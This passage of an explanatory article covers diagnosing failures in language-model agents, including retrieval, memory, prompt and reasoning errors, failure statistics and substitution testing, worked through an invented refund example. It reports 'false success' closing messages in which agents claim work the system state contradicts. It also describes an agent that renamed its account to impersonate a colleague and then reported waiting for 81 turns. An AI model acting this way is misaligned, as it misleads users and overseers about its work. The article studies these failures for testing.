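# Diagnosing and validating failures in language-model agents before deployment

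## What is a language-model agent, and when has it failed?

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool can be a web search, a command line, a customer database or a payment service, so an agent can change records and move money as well as write text. Companies use agents to repair software, answer support requests and work through incidents in cloud services. Diagnosing an agent means finding out why an attempt at a task went wrong, and validating it means gathering evidence before release that it will do its work properly. Both require a clear understanding of the agent's parts and of what counts as a failure.

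### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only turns input text into output text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, makes it an agent. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state and when work may stop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, details of the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This basic loop repeats until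 the model writes a message without a tool call, which ends the work even if the work is wrong.

Codex resends the whole history to the model at every pass, so the prompt keeps growing. The prompt has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can handle in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and the model no longer receives any detail that the shorter version omits.

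A failure can begin in any of four parts of an agent, here called layers:

- The prompt holds the instructions, rules and tool descriptions. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test of agents, builds it from separate modules for the agent's persona, stored memory, tool usage, environment, behavioural rules and special skills.
- Retrieval is the search that picks documents for the model to read.
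- Memory is what the agent keeps for later, such as notes, summaries and facts from earlier sessions.
- Reasoning covers the model's choice of the next action and its reading of what the tool returned.

Retrieval can be a large part of an agent's job. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank whose support agent must find its rules among 698 documents. The average task requires 18.6 of those documents and between nine and ten tool calls. The best agent, on a model current in early 2026, completed about a quarter of the tasks on the first attempt. When the researchers put the necessary documents into the context window, the best result rose only to about 40%, so much of the difficulty lay in applying the rules rather than finding them.

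Instructions, retrieved pages and stored notes all reach the model as text in the same context window. Codex labels each item with a role that sets its priority, but the role doesn't indicate whether the content is still current.

The harness can also fail when the model makes no mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned a public collection of failed runs and found that the model provider's content filter had cut off 26 of one system's 58 runs. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A test of an agent therefore always tests the model and harness together.

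### A refund that goes wrong

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. A step is one action and its result, and the trace is the log of all steps in a run. A checker is a program that determines from the final state or output whether the agent did the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial", "transcript" and "grader" for run, trace and checker, though its graders can also be models or people. Many papers call a run a "trajectory".

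*ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines the same idea formally. A task consists of a description, an initial state, a set of tools and a checker *v*, which compares the final state with the initial one and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The agent's closing message is not an input to *v*. In Anthropic's example, an agent can tell a traveller that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

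Suppose a shop lets an agent handle refunds. Last year the shop refunded opened goods in full. It now keeps 15% as a restocking fee, but the old policy page is still in its document store. A customer returns a pair of opened headphones that cost $100, so the right refund is $85. The run goes as follows.

1. The agent looks up the order with one digit wrong. The tool returns "order not found".
2. It repeats the lookup with the right number and gets the order.
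3. It searches the policy documents for refunds on opened goods. The search returns last year's page and misses the current one.
4. It saves a note to memory: refund due, $100.
5. It opens the return record to make sure that the parcel has arrived. The record confirms this and also contains the entry "restocking fee applies", which the agent does not use.
6. It calls the refund tool with $100. The tool returns "success".
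7. It tells the customer that it has refunded $100 in line with the shop's policy, and the run ends.

The example is invented, but researchers have measured something close to it. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of support agents, removed the clause that named the team responsible for a certain kind of request. The right response was to leave the team field alone or hand the ticket over. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket. They sent it to a team that appeared only in a retired note, marked as no longer applicable, and assured the customer that the ticket was there. Accuracy held up when the researchers added visibly dated drafts to a complete set of documents, so outdated pages did no harm by themselves. The refund run goes wrong because the current page never reaches the model.

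### Causes, symptoms and errors that do not matter

Engineers of dependable computer systems distinguish faults, errors and failures, and Wang and colleagues apply these terms to agents. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. In the refund run, the fault is in step 3, where retrieval supplies the wrong page, though one could trace the cause further back to whoever left the page in the store. The note in step 4 is an error in the agent's state, and the payment in step 6 is the failure.

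The symptom is the place where the damage shows. Here that may be weeks later, when a bookkeeper finds $15 missing. Even within a run the distance can be considerable. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on seven models from 2025, with two people checking every label. Half of the runs had made the mistake that settled their fate by step 7. The typical run was beyond recovery at around step 12 and gave the first visible sign of trouble at around step 16. The early start is not universal. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, found that the responsible step often came in the middle of the run or later in 486 failed customer-service and coding runs, where agents first spend a long time collecting information. (Studies often call such a step the decisive step, and their definitions differ.)

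A symptom is also weak evidence of its cause. The same $100 refund could result from a prompt that omits the fee, a note left over from another customer, or a misreading of the correct page. Among the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 44 showed the symptom "incorrect verification", and these had five kinds of cause, including invented facts and a garbled handover between agents.

Step 1 is a recovered error. The agent typed a wrong number, then noticed and corrected it, so the mistake did not affect the outcome. Anyone who reads the trace from the top and stops at the first apparent error will stop there. Recovered errors are common even in runs that fail. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs and counted 381, with one critical error per run. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, 104 persisted to the end, and 22 stayed uncorrected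 but had no effect, such as a miscount that no later decision used. Because agents often recover from errors, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, asked their annotators first to mark all failures in a run, including those from which the agent recovered, and then to pick the earliest one from which it did not.

Step 5 was the agent's last good chance to avoid the failure, though it looks harmless. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of 95 failed runs, an observation or message contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure showed. In 41 of the 68, no agent mentioned this evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on anyway. A language model made these annotations, and Wang and colleagues report no human check of them, so the exact shares are uncertain. The runs also come from collections published in 2025.

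The refund run is a silent failure because it misses its goal without crashing or producing an error message that identifies the mistake. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes a narrower kind called false success, in which the agent claims to have completed something that the state of the system contradicts, such as a refund that is missing from the database. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families. False success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the state independently. The labels are based on the wording of the closing message in runs that the checker had marked as failed, so the count probably includes runs like the refund example, in which the payment is real and only the amount is wrong.

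*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses "silent failure" differently, to mean code that passes its tests but is insecure. This happened in 170 of 1,030 runs.

### Accuracy, safety and consistency

Validation is meant to show that an agent is accurate, safe and consistent. An accurate agent reaches the right end state. A safe agent avoids harmful or unauthorised actions on the way there. A consistent agent does both across repeated runs and across inputs that amount to the same request.

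An accuracy score is only as reliable as the test's description of the correct end state. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution than the one the test expected.

Assessing an agent's safety requires examining the whole run. Wang and colleagues distinguish task completion, which requires the goal to be met in the final state, from policy-compliant completion. The latter also requires every action to belong to an authorised set and certain conditions to hold throughout the run. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. The agent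 also failed to meet the goal, but renaming the account would have been a violation even if it had found the code.

In the refund example, the agent can have one of the two properties without the other. Suppose it finds the current policy and pays $85, but first opens other customers' orders to see what they received. The end state is right and the checker returns 1, yet the agent has looked at personal data it had no legitimate reason to read. Or suppose it finds two conflicting policy pages, pays nothing and passes the case to an employee. That is safe, but the customer still has no refund. The original run fails on both counts, since a payment above the permitted amount is both a wrong result and an unauthorised action. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violation in the customer-service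 runs it covers.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often a correct end state hides improper conduct. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail support tasks, and re-examined the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of these, depending on the model and the domain, were what they call corrupt successes. This range calls for caution because it includes agents that misinformed the customer or ignored a stated preference, not only those that acted unsafely, and because the model judge was GPT-5, one of the three agents under test. Even the low end is too high for a developer to treat a correct end state as proof of proper conduct.

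The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task, the probability of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Applying the same calculation to an average over many tasks gives too low a figure, because an agent almost always succeeds at some tasks and almost never at others. On the retail tasks of Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of single runs, and it succeeded in all four runs on 58% of tasks, compared with the 39% that 0.79⁴ would give.

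Since pass^k falls whenever accuracy falls, it does not isolate consistency. To isolate it, Rabanser and colleagues compute (2*p* − 1)² for a task with success rate *p*. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A shop's agent would score 1 if its search always ranked the old policy first, even though it would overpay every customer. An agent is inconsistent across wordings if it pays $85 when the customer writes "opened" and $100 when she writes "unsealed", because the two words bring up different pages. Rabanser and colleagues classify sensitivity to wording under robustness, separately from consistency. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) instead lists consistency across equivalent inputs as its own measure, next to task success and rule compliance, and advises against merging the measures into one score.

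### Why ordinary debugging falls short

Programmers usually debug ordinary software by repeating the input until the fault appears again, then following the error message to a line of code. This still works for parts of an agent. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. The two most common root causes were data in a format the receiving software did not expect (28%) and changes in the libraries the code relied on (22%).

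If the developer reruns the refund task, the agent may retrieve the current policy and pay $85, leaving no failure to examine. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* lists this variation as one reason failures are hard to reproduce. Developers cannot simply turn it off. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and, wherever the model allowed it, set to zero the temperature, which controls random choice among possible next words. Outcomes still differed between runs, which they attribute to sources such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

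The agent's closing message doesn't help either, because it reads the same whether the amount is right or wrong. Advani had five models from 2024 and 2025 judge whether agents had completed their tasks. Runs in which the agent confidently said it had finished scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened in the database. People who can see the output can do better, at least in the one production system that *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed for eight weeks. The best detector there was a person who read what the agent had written. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the system's new kinds of silent failure, although they stopped 87% from happening again.

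## How do failures arise in prompts, retrieval, memory and reasoning?

Each of an agent's four layers (prompts, retrieval, memory and reasoning) fails in its own ways. Researchers isolate these failures with controlled experiments that change one part of a system and keep the rest fixed.

### Prompt: gaps, conflicts and late requirements

A prompt can omit a requirement, contain conflicting instructions, or supply a requirement after the model has already committed to an answer. If the shop's prompt never mentions restocking fees and retrieval returns nothing about them, the model has to guess, and a full refund is a reasonable guess. If the prompt tells the agent to follow the policy documents but also includes a holiday-season instruction to refund every return in full, the agent cannot obey both.

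Models seem to notice contradictions more readily than missing information. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave unsolvable tasks to 12 models from 2024 and 2025 and counted how often each declined to make a plan. When the constraints contradicted each other, the models declined 60% to 80% of the tasks. When necessary information was missing, they declined 6% to 65%, with GPT-5 declining only 40%. Conflicts in a working prompt can be milder than those in the test, because the agent can obey one instruction, break the other and still finish the task.

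The timing of a requirement also matters. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool calls, arithmetic, captions and summaries, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one of the original problems, the model must work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the model first learns only that the user wants to know when Jay will be ready, and it may learn about the melting last.

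Each of 15 models attempted the instructions ten times in each of three forms: the original, the original split into pieces spread over a conversation, and the same pieces in a single bulleted list. The models performed 95.1% as well with the list as with the original, so splitting the instructions lost little information. Spreading the pieces over a conversation cut performance by 39% on average.

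Most of this loss came from models becoming less consistent. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi measured a model's best-case performance by the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Best-case performance fell by 16%, while unreliability grew by 112%. A developer who reruns a failed conversation of this kind may therefore see it succeed and wrongly conclude that nothing needs fixing.

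The models tended to propose a full answer too early, filling in what they did not know with assumptions, and then relied on that answer when the missing pieces arrived. This problem persisted even when a final message repeated all the pieces. On four of the six tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6 out of 100 when it received that message at the end of a piecemeal conversation, compared with 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one list from the start. The last message contained everything it needed in both cases, so the difference comes from the earlier conversation.

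The newest models in this experiment date from the first half of 2025, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models. The experiment also used a model to play the user, and it always supplied every piece of information eventually, whereas real customers sometimes never mention a decisive detail.

### Retrieval: absent, outranked, outdated or ignored

A search can fail because the right document is not in the store, because it ranks below the cut-off, or because an older version ranks above it. Even when the right document reaches the model, the model may fail to use it. The fixes are, respectively, to write the missing document, improve the ranking, delete the old version, and change the model or its instructions.

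*Sufficient Context* (2024) labels the retrieved documents as sufficient or insufficient for inferring the answer, and separately labels the model's response as correct, an abstention or a hallucination. If the documents were insufficient and the answer was wrong, retrieval failed first, although the model should also have abstained. If the documents were sufficient and the answer was wrong, improving the search will not help. A correct answer from insufficient documents also deserves attention, because the model may have guessed or relied on something it learned in training.

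A newer experiment shows how search can get worse even when no stored text is removed or changed. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested assistants that talk to a simulated user over 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens (word fragments). The simplest system stored every passage word for word and searched for those relevant to the current question. Later sessions added competing material, such as the same kind of detail about other people. Programs scored the answers against a key, without a model judge.

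Between session 8 and session 50, accuracy on facts that had never changed and were still in the store fell by 0.37 on a 0-to-1 scale with both GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, and the much newer GPT-6 Luna. It fell by 0.29 with Claude Haiku 5.5. A better model helps little here because it often never receives the right passage. With GPT-4o mini, the agent rarely answered that it did not know and increasingly gave another person's value. The test asked for only a value, which discourages "don't know" answers, so real agents may give them somewhat more often.

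Outdated information caused even more errors. When facts had changed during the sessions, the same system with the two GPT models gave a superseded value in 54% to 57% of cases at the end of the sessions. The store held both the old and new values, and the search did not favour the newer one. The same problem occurs in the refund run, where last year's policy page outranks the current one.

Accuracy fell further when Zhu and colleagues replaced direct questions with requests that depended on a stored fact, such as drafting an email to "my gym". For these requests, the agent has to work out what to search for. A developer who tests retrieval only with direct questions will therefore overestimate how well it works in an agent.

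Studies disagree about how often models ignore documents they have received. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), three memory systems had already retrieved the relevant entry in 61–62% of their errors. By contrast, *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) replaced a model's search results with clean evidence. The model's accuracy rose to 93.3%, so most of its failures came from the search.

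The tasks explain much of the disagreement. The second test required the model to combine scattered pieces of evidence, which it did well once it had them. The first included cases where a stored memory conflicted with other evidence, and the model had to decide which to trust. Even on those conflict cases the systems differed: A-Mem failed mainly after retrieval and LightMem mainly at retrieval. Published shares are thus a poor guide to where a particular agent fails. (A page can also contain instructions that an attacker planted there, in which case retrieving it successfully does the harm.)

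### Memory: false entries, missed updates and lost details

An agent also searches its memory, so memory has all the problems of retrieval. Because the agent writes that memory itself, it can also record something false, fail to record something important, keep a fact that is out of date, or drop a detail when it shortens the history.

Most tests of memory only ask questions at the end, so they don't reveal where an error entered. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores each memory operation separately. It uses long generated conversations with 20 simulated users and labels about 15,000 facts that a memory should hold. After each relevant session, it checks what the system has stored, whether it has updated older entries, and whether it can answer questions. The conversations also contain planted false details, which the assistant mentions but the user never confirms. For example,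 the user has friends called Linda and Joseph, but the assistant mentions "Linda and Mark", and the system may then store Mark as a friend. The results for four of the systems on the shorter conversations are below.

| System | Facts stored | Updates made correctly | Planted false details ignored | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 44.9% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
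| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 51.8% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 80.8% | 35.3% |

Nearly all the failed updates were omissions. Wrong updates made up less than 2% of cases, but this is weak evidence that systems update reliably, because a system that never stored the old fact has nothing to update. Failures to store facts therefore lead to failed updates and then to wrong answers. When Chen and colleagues added irrelevant dialogue to bring the conversations to about a million tokens per user, Mem0 stored only 3.2% of the facts and answered 28.1% of the questions correctly.

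The table also shows a trade-off. MemOS stored more true facts than any other system but was the worst at ignoring false ones, while Memobase stored little of either. The ranking warrants caution because GPT-4o both wrote and judged the answers, and some of the benchmark's creators work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS.

Shortening the history causes a subtler loss, in which an entry survives without the detail that matters. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts", which a summary may reduce to "allergic to peanuts". In one of its recorded cases, a fictional character builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory kept the automatons and a note about his motivation chart but lost the threshold. When asked whether he would start building at 5 out of 10, the model answered "Probably not"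 and added that he might tinker. The correct answer was a plain no. The same loss would occur in a refund agent if "refund opened goods less 15%" were shortened to "refund opened goods".

Storing everything word for word avoids this but makes retrieval harder. Garg and colleagues found that a word-for-word store did best when the answer depended on a single qualifying condition, and worst when the agent had to find several scattered facts. The study of stability and plasticity similarly found that systems lost more information in storage as they compressed more, while the rate at which the model misread retrieved information stayed roughly constant.

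It is less clear whether a stronger model would solve the problem. Garg and colleagues found that stronger models did not generally improve the memory systems, and concluded that the design of the memory was the limit. Zhu and colleagues, who included models from later in 2026, found that the effect of a stronger model depends on its job. When the model managed the memory by writing its own notes, GPT-4o mini had lost 76% of the facts by session 50, while GPT-6 Luna had lost only 9%. In a memory that repeatedly consolidates its contents, GPT-4o mini lost 88% and GPT-6 Luna lost 97%.

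Replacing the model that maintains an agent's memory can cause stored facts to be lost. Zhu and colleagues swapped this model at session 30 and compared the result with an otherwise identical run without the swap. In the consolidating memory built by Claude Haiku 4.5, the swap lowered the share of surviving facts by 64 percentage points. It hardly affected stores that keep the original passages. Developers who upgrade a model therefore need to test it on memories the old model wrote as well as on new ones.

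### Reasoning: bad plans, misreadings, loops and early stops

An agent with the right instructions, documents and memories can still go wrong. It may choose a plan that cannot work, misread what a tool returned, act against its own reasoning, repeat itself, or stop before the task is done. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines an action mismatch as an action that contradicts the reasoning before it. The refund agent would commit one if it wrote that it had to check for a restocking fee and then called the refund tool without checking. It would stop too early if it told the customer the money was on its way without calling the tool.

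These failures differ in how many steps of the trace a reader must see to recognize them. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated environment that walks back and forth between a yard and an office. Each move looks sensible on its own, so the loop is visible only across several steps. A single step is enough to show "feedback blindness", the paper's term for ignoring an explicit warning and taking the wrong action anyway. Similarly, in step 5 of the refund run, the agent pays in full even though the return record mentions the fee.

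An agent can misread evidence even when it has found the right evidence. *Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examined 141 failed runs of an agent that answered questions about proteins. In 68 of them, the agent had found the correct evidence but failed to connect it to the correct answer. Another 36 rested on a false factual claim.

Sun and colleagues studied bad plans separately from bad execution by having models write a complete plan, including every tool call, before doing anything. A model judge then decided whether the plan would work. In one experiment, they added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. The share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4% for GPT-5 and from 79.3% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

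The effect was much smaller when the models only had to choose their next actions and could see the results of earlier ones. In that setting, GPT-5 fell from 85.3% to 78.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 86.7% to 85.7%. A model that writes a complete plan can pick a wrong tool at any step and gets no feedback that could correct it. Several weaker models lost almost nothing in either setting, but most of their complete plans were wrong to begin with.

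This experiment also shows that the boundary between layers is partly a matter of convenience. The errors count as reasoning failures because the model makes the wrong choice, but the tool descriptions are part of the prompt, and a developer could prevent many of these errors by removing tools the task does not need.

### How errors spread

The simplest account of long runs treats every step as an independent risk. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the run, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. An agent that is right 99% of the time completes 50 steps with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

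*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With *s* = 0.5, an agent that is 99% accurate per step reaches about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate reaches about 693. Small gains in this accuracy can thus make much longer tasks feasible.

The formula is useful for intuition but misleading as a forecast, partly because steps are not equally difficult. If 49 steps never fail and one fails half the time, the average accuracy is still 99%, but the run succeeds in only 50% of attempts, and effort spent improving the other 49 steps would be wasted.

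A second reason is that agents recover from some mistakes. In the failed runs that Qi and colleagues annotated, agents later repaired more than half of all local errors. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and repairs half of these errors, 0.5% of its steps leave an unrepaired error. Its chance of completing 50 steps is 0.995^50, about 78% instead of 61%.

The third problem has the opposite effect, because errors make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which bad planning or missing knowledge could cause almost no errors. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more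 than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

Long input alone could explain such a decline, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, although the length of the history was the same. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so earlier mistakes make further ones more likely.

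Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many agents now run on such models, so the effect should not be assumed to apply to them. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three agent tests by hand, and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. However, they looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, which can also happen when the same outdated document misleads an agent every time.

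Self-conditioning, in which an agent's earlier errors make later ones more likely, matters because agents can recover. If every error were fatal, the higher chance of a second would make no difference. After one mistake, an agent may have to notice and repair several errors to get back on course, while bad examples accumulate in its context.

The content of an error may also affect how far it spreads through later steps. Feng and colleagues corrected false claims in their 141 failed runs and let the agent continue from there. The agent then reached a correct answer in 65 runs (46%). It did so in 49% of the 68 runs where it had connected good evidence to the wrong answer, and in 36% of the 36 runs where it had adopted a false fact. They argue that later steps build on a false premise. That is plausible, but with so few runs in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

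An error in memory can outlast the run. The refund agent's note "refund due, $100" causes harm once. If the agent also saves "opened goods: refund in full", every later run that retrieves this note starts with the error.

### Telling the layers apart by substitution

Errors pass from one stage to the next, so the last stage often appears to be at fault. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested a diagnostic model that read the full record of how a memory system reached a wrong answer. In 74% of its first diagnoses, the model blamed the answering stage, which comes last. The repairs that followed corrected 32% of the failures, excluding yes/no questions, compared with 31% for simply answering again step by step. An early version that checked one stage at a time corrected 60%.

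Another case from *MemDoctor* shows why examining the final stage can mislead a diagnosis. The researchers deleted a figure from a stored record, leaving only the statement that a change cut delivery times "by a significant amount". The system gave that answer, which matched the record. Only a separate check found that the record lacked the amount the question asked for.

Substitution tests a suspicion directly. The tester replaces what one layer supplies with something known to be correct, runs the agent many times, and compares the success rate with that of the unchanged agent. If success rises, the replaced layer was holding the agent back. Many runs are necessary because outcomes vary even when nothing has changed. (Replay is a different technique, which continues one recorded run from a chosen step.)

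Zhu and colleagues apply this to memory in three conditions. In the first, the agent works as usual. In the second, a perfect search fetches the relevant entries from the memory the agent wrote. In the third, the agent receives the relevant passages from the original conversations, which bypasses both its search and its writing. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the accuracies in these conditions, then:

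- the loss from searching is *A*₂ − *A*₁;
- the loss from writing is *A*₃ − *A*₂;
- the loss from using the information is 1 − *A*₃.

The three losses add up to 1 − *A*₁, the agent's total error rate. Zhu and colleagues use the result as a guide to which stage is most worth repairing, and do not claim that it divides the errors exactly by cause.

The substitute has to be exactly what a perfect layer would supply. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the perfect search also returned the competing values and did not mark the right one, so the model still had to choose. If a tester gave the refund agent the sentence "pay $85" in place of the policy page, the agent would no longer have to read the policy or calculate the fee, so a success would not show that retrieval in particular had caused the original failure.

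*Know It, Act on It* (2026) examines 722 cases in which an assistant could state a user's preference when asked but did not act on it. To find the cause, the researchers first inserted the passage of conversation that contained the preference. If the assistant then acted correctly, its search had caused the failure. If not, they inserted the preference itself, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If the assistant now succeeded, it had failed to extract the preference from the passage. If it still failed, it could not apply the preference. Extraction failures were the most common.

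This example, with invented figures, shows how the method can mislead. Suppose the refund agent's search returns last year's policy, and its memory contains an old note saying that opened goods get a full refund. The shop tests two substitutions, replacing the search results with the current policy page and removing the old note from memory. It runs the agent 400 times in each condition.

| Search results | Memory | Correct refunds |
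|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Current policy supplied | Unchanged | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Unchanged | Old note removed | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Current policy supplied | Old note removed | 340 of 400 (85%) |

If the shop corrects retrieval first, success rises by 10 points and correcting memory afterwards adds 35, so memory appears to be the main problem. If it corrects memory first, success rises by only 5 points and correcting retrieval afterwards adds 40, so retrieval appears to be the main problem. The apparent cause depends on the order of correction, even though the data are the same, because each source of the old rule is enough to mislead the agent in many runs. Removing one achieves little while the other remains.

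The second order is more likely to mislead. With 400 independent runs per condition, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 7 points between two such rates. A tester who corrected memory first would therefore attribute the 5-point difference to chance and wrongly rule out memory as a cause.

In real systems too, the value of a change depends on what else is in place. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), which tests an investment system made of several modules, records a substitution that brings no gain as "unresolved", because a later module that ignores its input can hide the benefit of repairing an earlier one. Some of the repairs in that system worked only in combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested five optional components of an agent in all 32 combinations, switching them on and off rather than correcting their output. It counted 183 violations of diminishing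 returns, in which a component helped more when added to a larger set of components than to a smaller one.

One remedy is to average each repair's gain over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. In the invented example, retrieval gets (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points and memory gets (35 + 5) / 2 = 20, for the full gain of 45. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends this for banks' forecasting systems, where the order of changes causes the same problem. The average doesn't depend on an arbitrary order, but it hides the fact most useful to the shop, that it has to make both repairs.

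It is therefore better to look at the individual conditions as well. Testing every combination of corrections takes 4 conditions for two layers, 8 for three and 16 for four. A smaller design for four layers uses 10 conditions: the unchanged agent, each correction alone, all corrections together, and all corrections except one. The last group reveals faults that testing each correction alone misses. In the refund example, removing only the memory correction from the fully corrected agent lowers success from 85% to 50%, which exposes the old note.

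The 15% of runs that still fail after both corrections point to the prompt, to reasoning or to a mistake in the test itself. The shop can test the prompt in the same way, by substituting a corrected one. Reasoning is harder to replace, but a tester can supply a correct plan, as Sinha and colleagues did in their word-and-number task. If the agent then succeeds, its planning was at fault. If it still fails, the tester should look at how it carries out the steps.

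## Which failures are most common?

Several research groups have read failed runs and counted what went wrong, so that developers can look for the most common failures first. Their rankings differ with the task, the model and the rule for choosing one cause per run. A few patterns recur, above all that agents misread, ignore or never collect the information a task depends on.

### Building categories from failed runs

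Barke and colleagues sorted 170 failed runs into nine categories, which they derived by open coding, a technique from qualitative research. Three annotators started without a list of categories, read runs step by step, and wrote a short description of each failure, based closely on the log. They compared each new description with the earlier ones, merged similar ones into broader categories, and continued until they found no new kinds of failure in further runs. They then finalized the definitions, labelled the remaining runs and relabelled the earlier ones. Annotating all 170 runs took 62.5 hours.

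Of the runs, 39 come from GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks; 42 from Flash, an agent that investigates incidents in cloud services; 44 from Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks; and 45 from older collections. Each run has one category, which describes the earliest failure the agent did not recover from.

| Category | What happened | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Older collections |
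|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from a result | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Instruction or plan adherence | It skipped required steps or added unplanned ones | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Under-specified user intent | It lacked information it needed at that point | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invention of new information | It added, changed or dropped information without grounds | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
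| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstood the goal and planned wrongly | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocked it | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
| System failure | It could not reach a tool or service | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Intent not supported | It had no tool for the requested action | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Invalid invocation | It made a malformed tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

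Misread tool output is the most common cause of failure on Flash and Magentic-One, and is tied for most common in the older collections. On τ-bench, the most common cause is missing information.

With so few runs, chance could easily produce some of these differences, such as the one in misread output, which accounts for 8 of 39 failures on τ-bench and 15 of 44 on Magentic-One. The difference in under-specified intent, 13 of 39 against none of 44, is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably arises because a simulated customer on τ-bench supplies details during a conversation, so the agent can act before it has them, whereas Magentic-One receives its whole question at the start.

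To check the labels, three annotators independently labelled the same 30 runs. Barke and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

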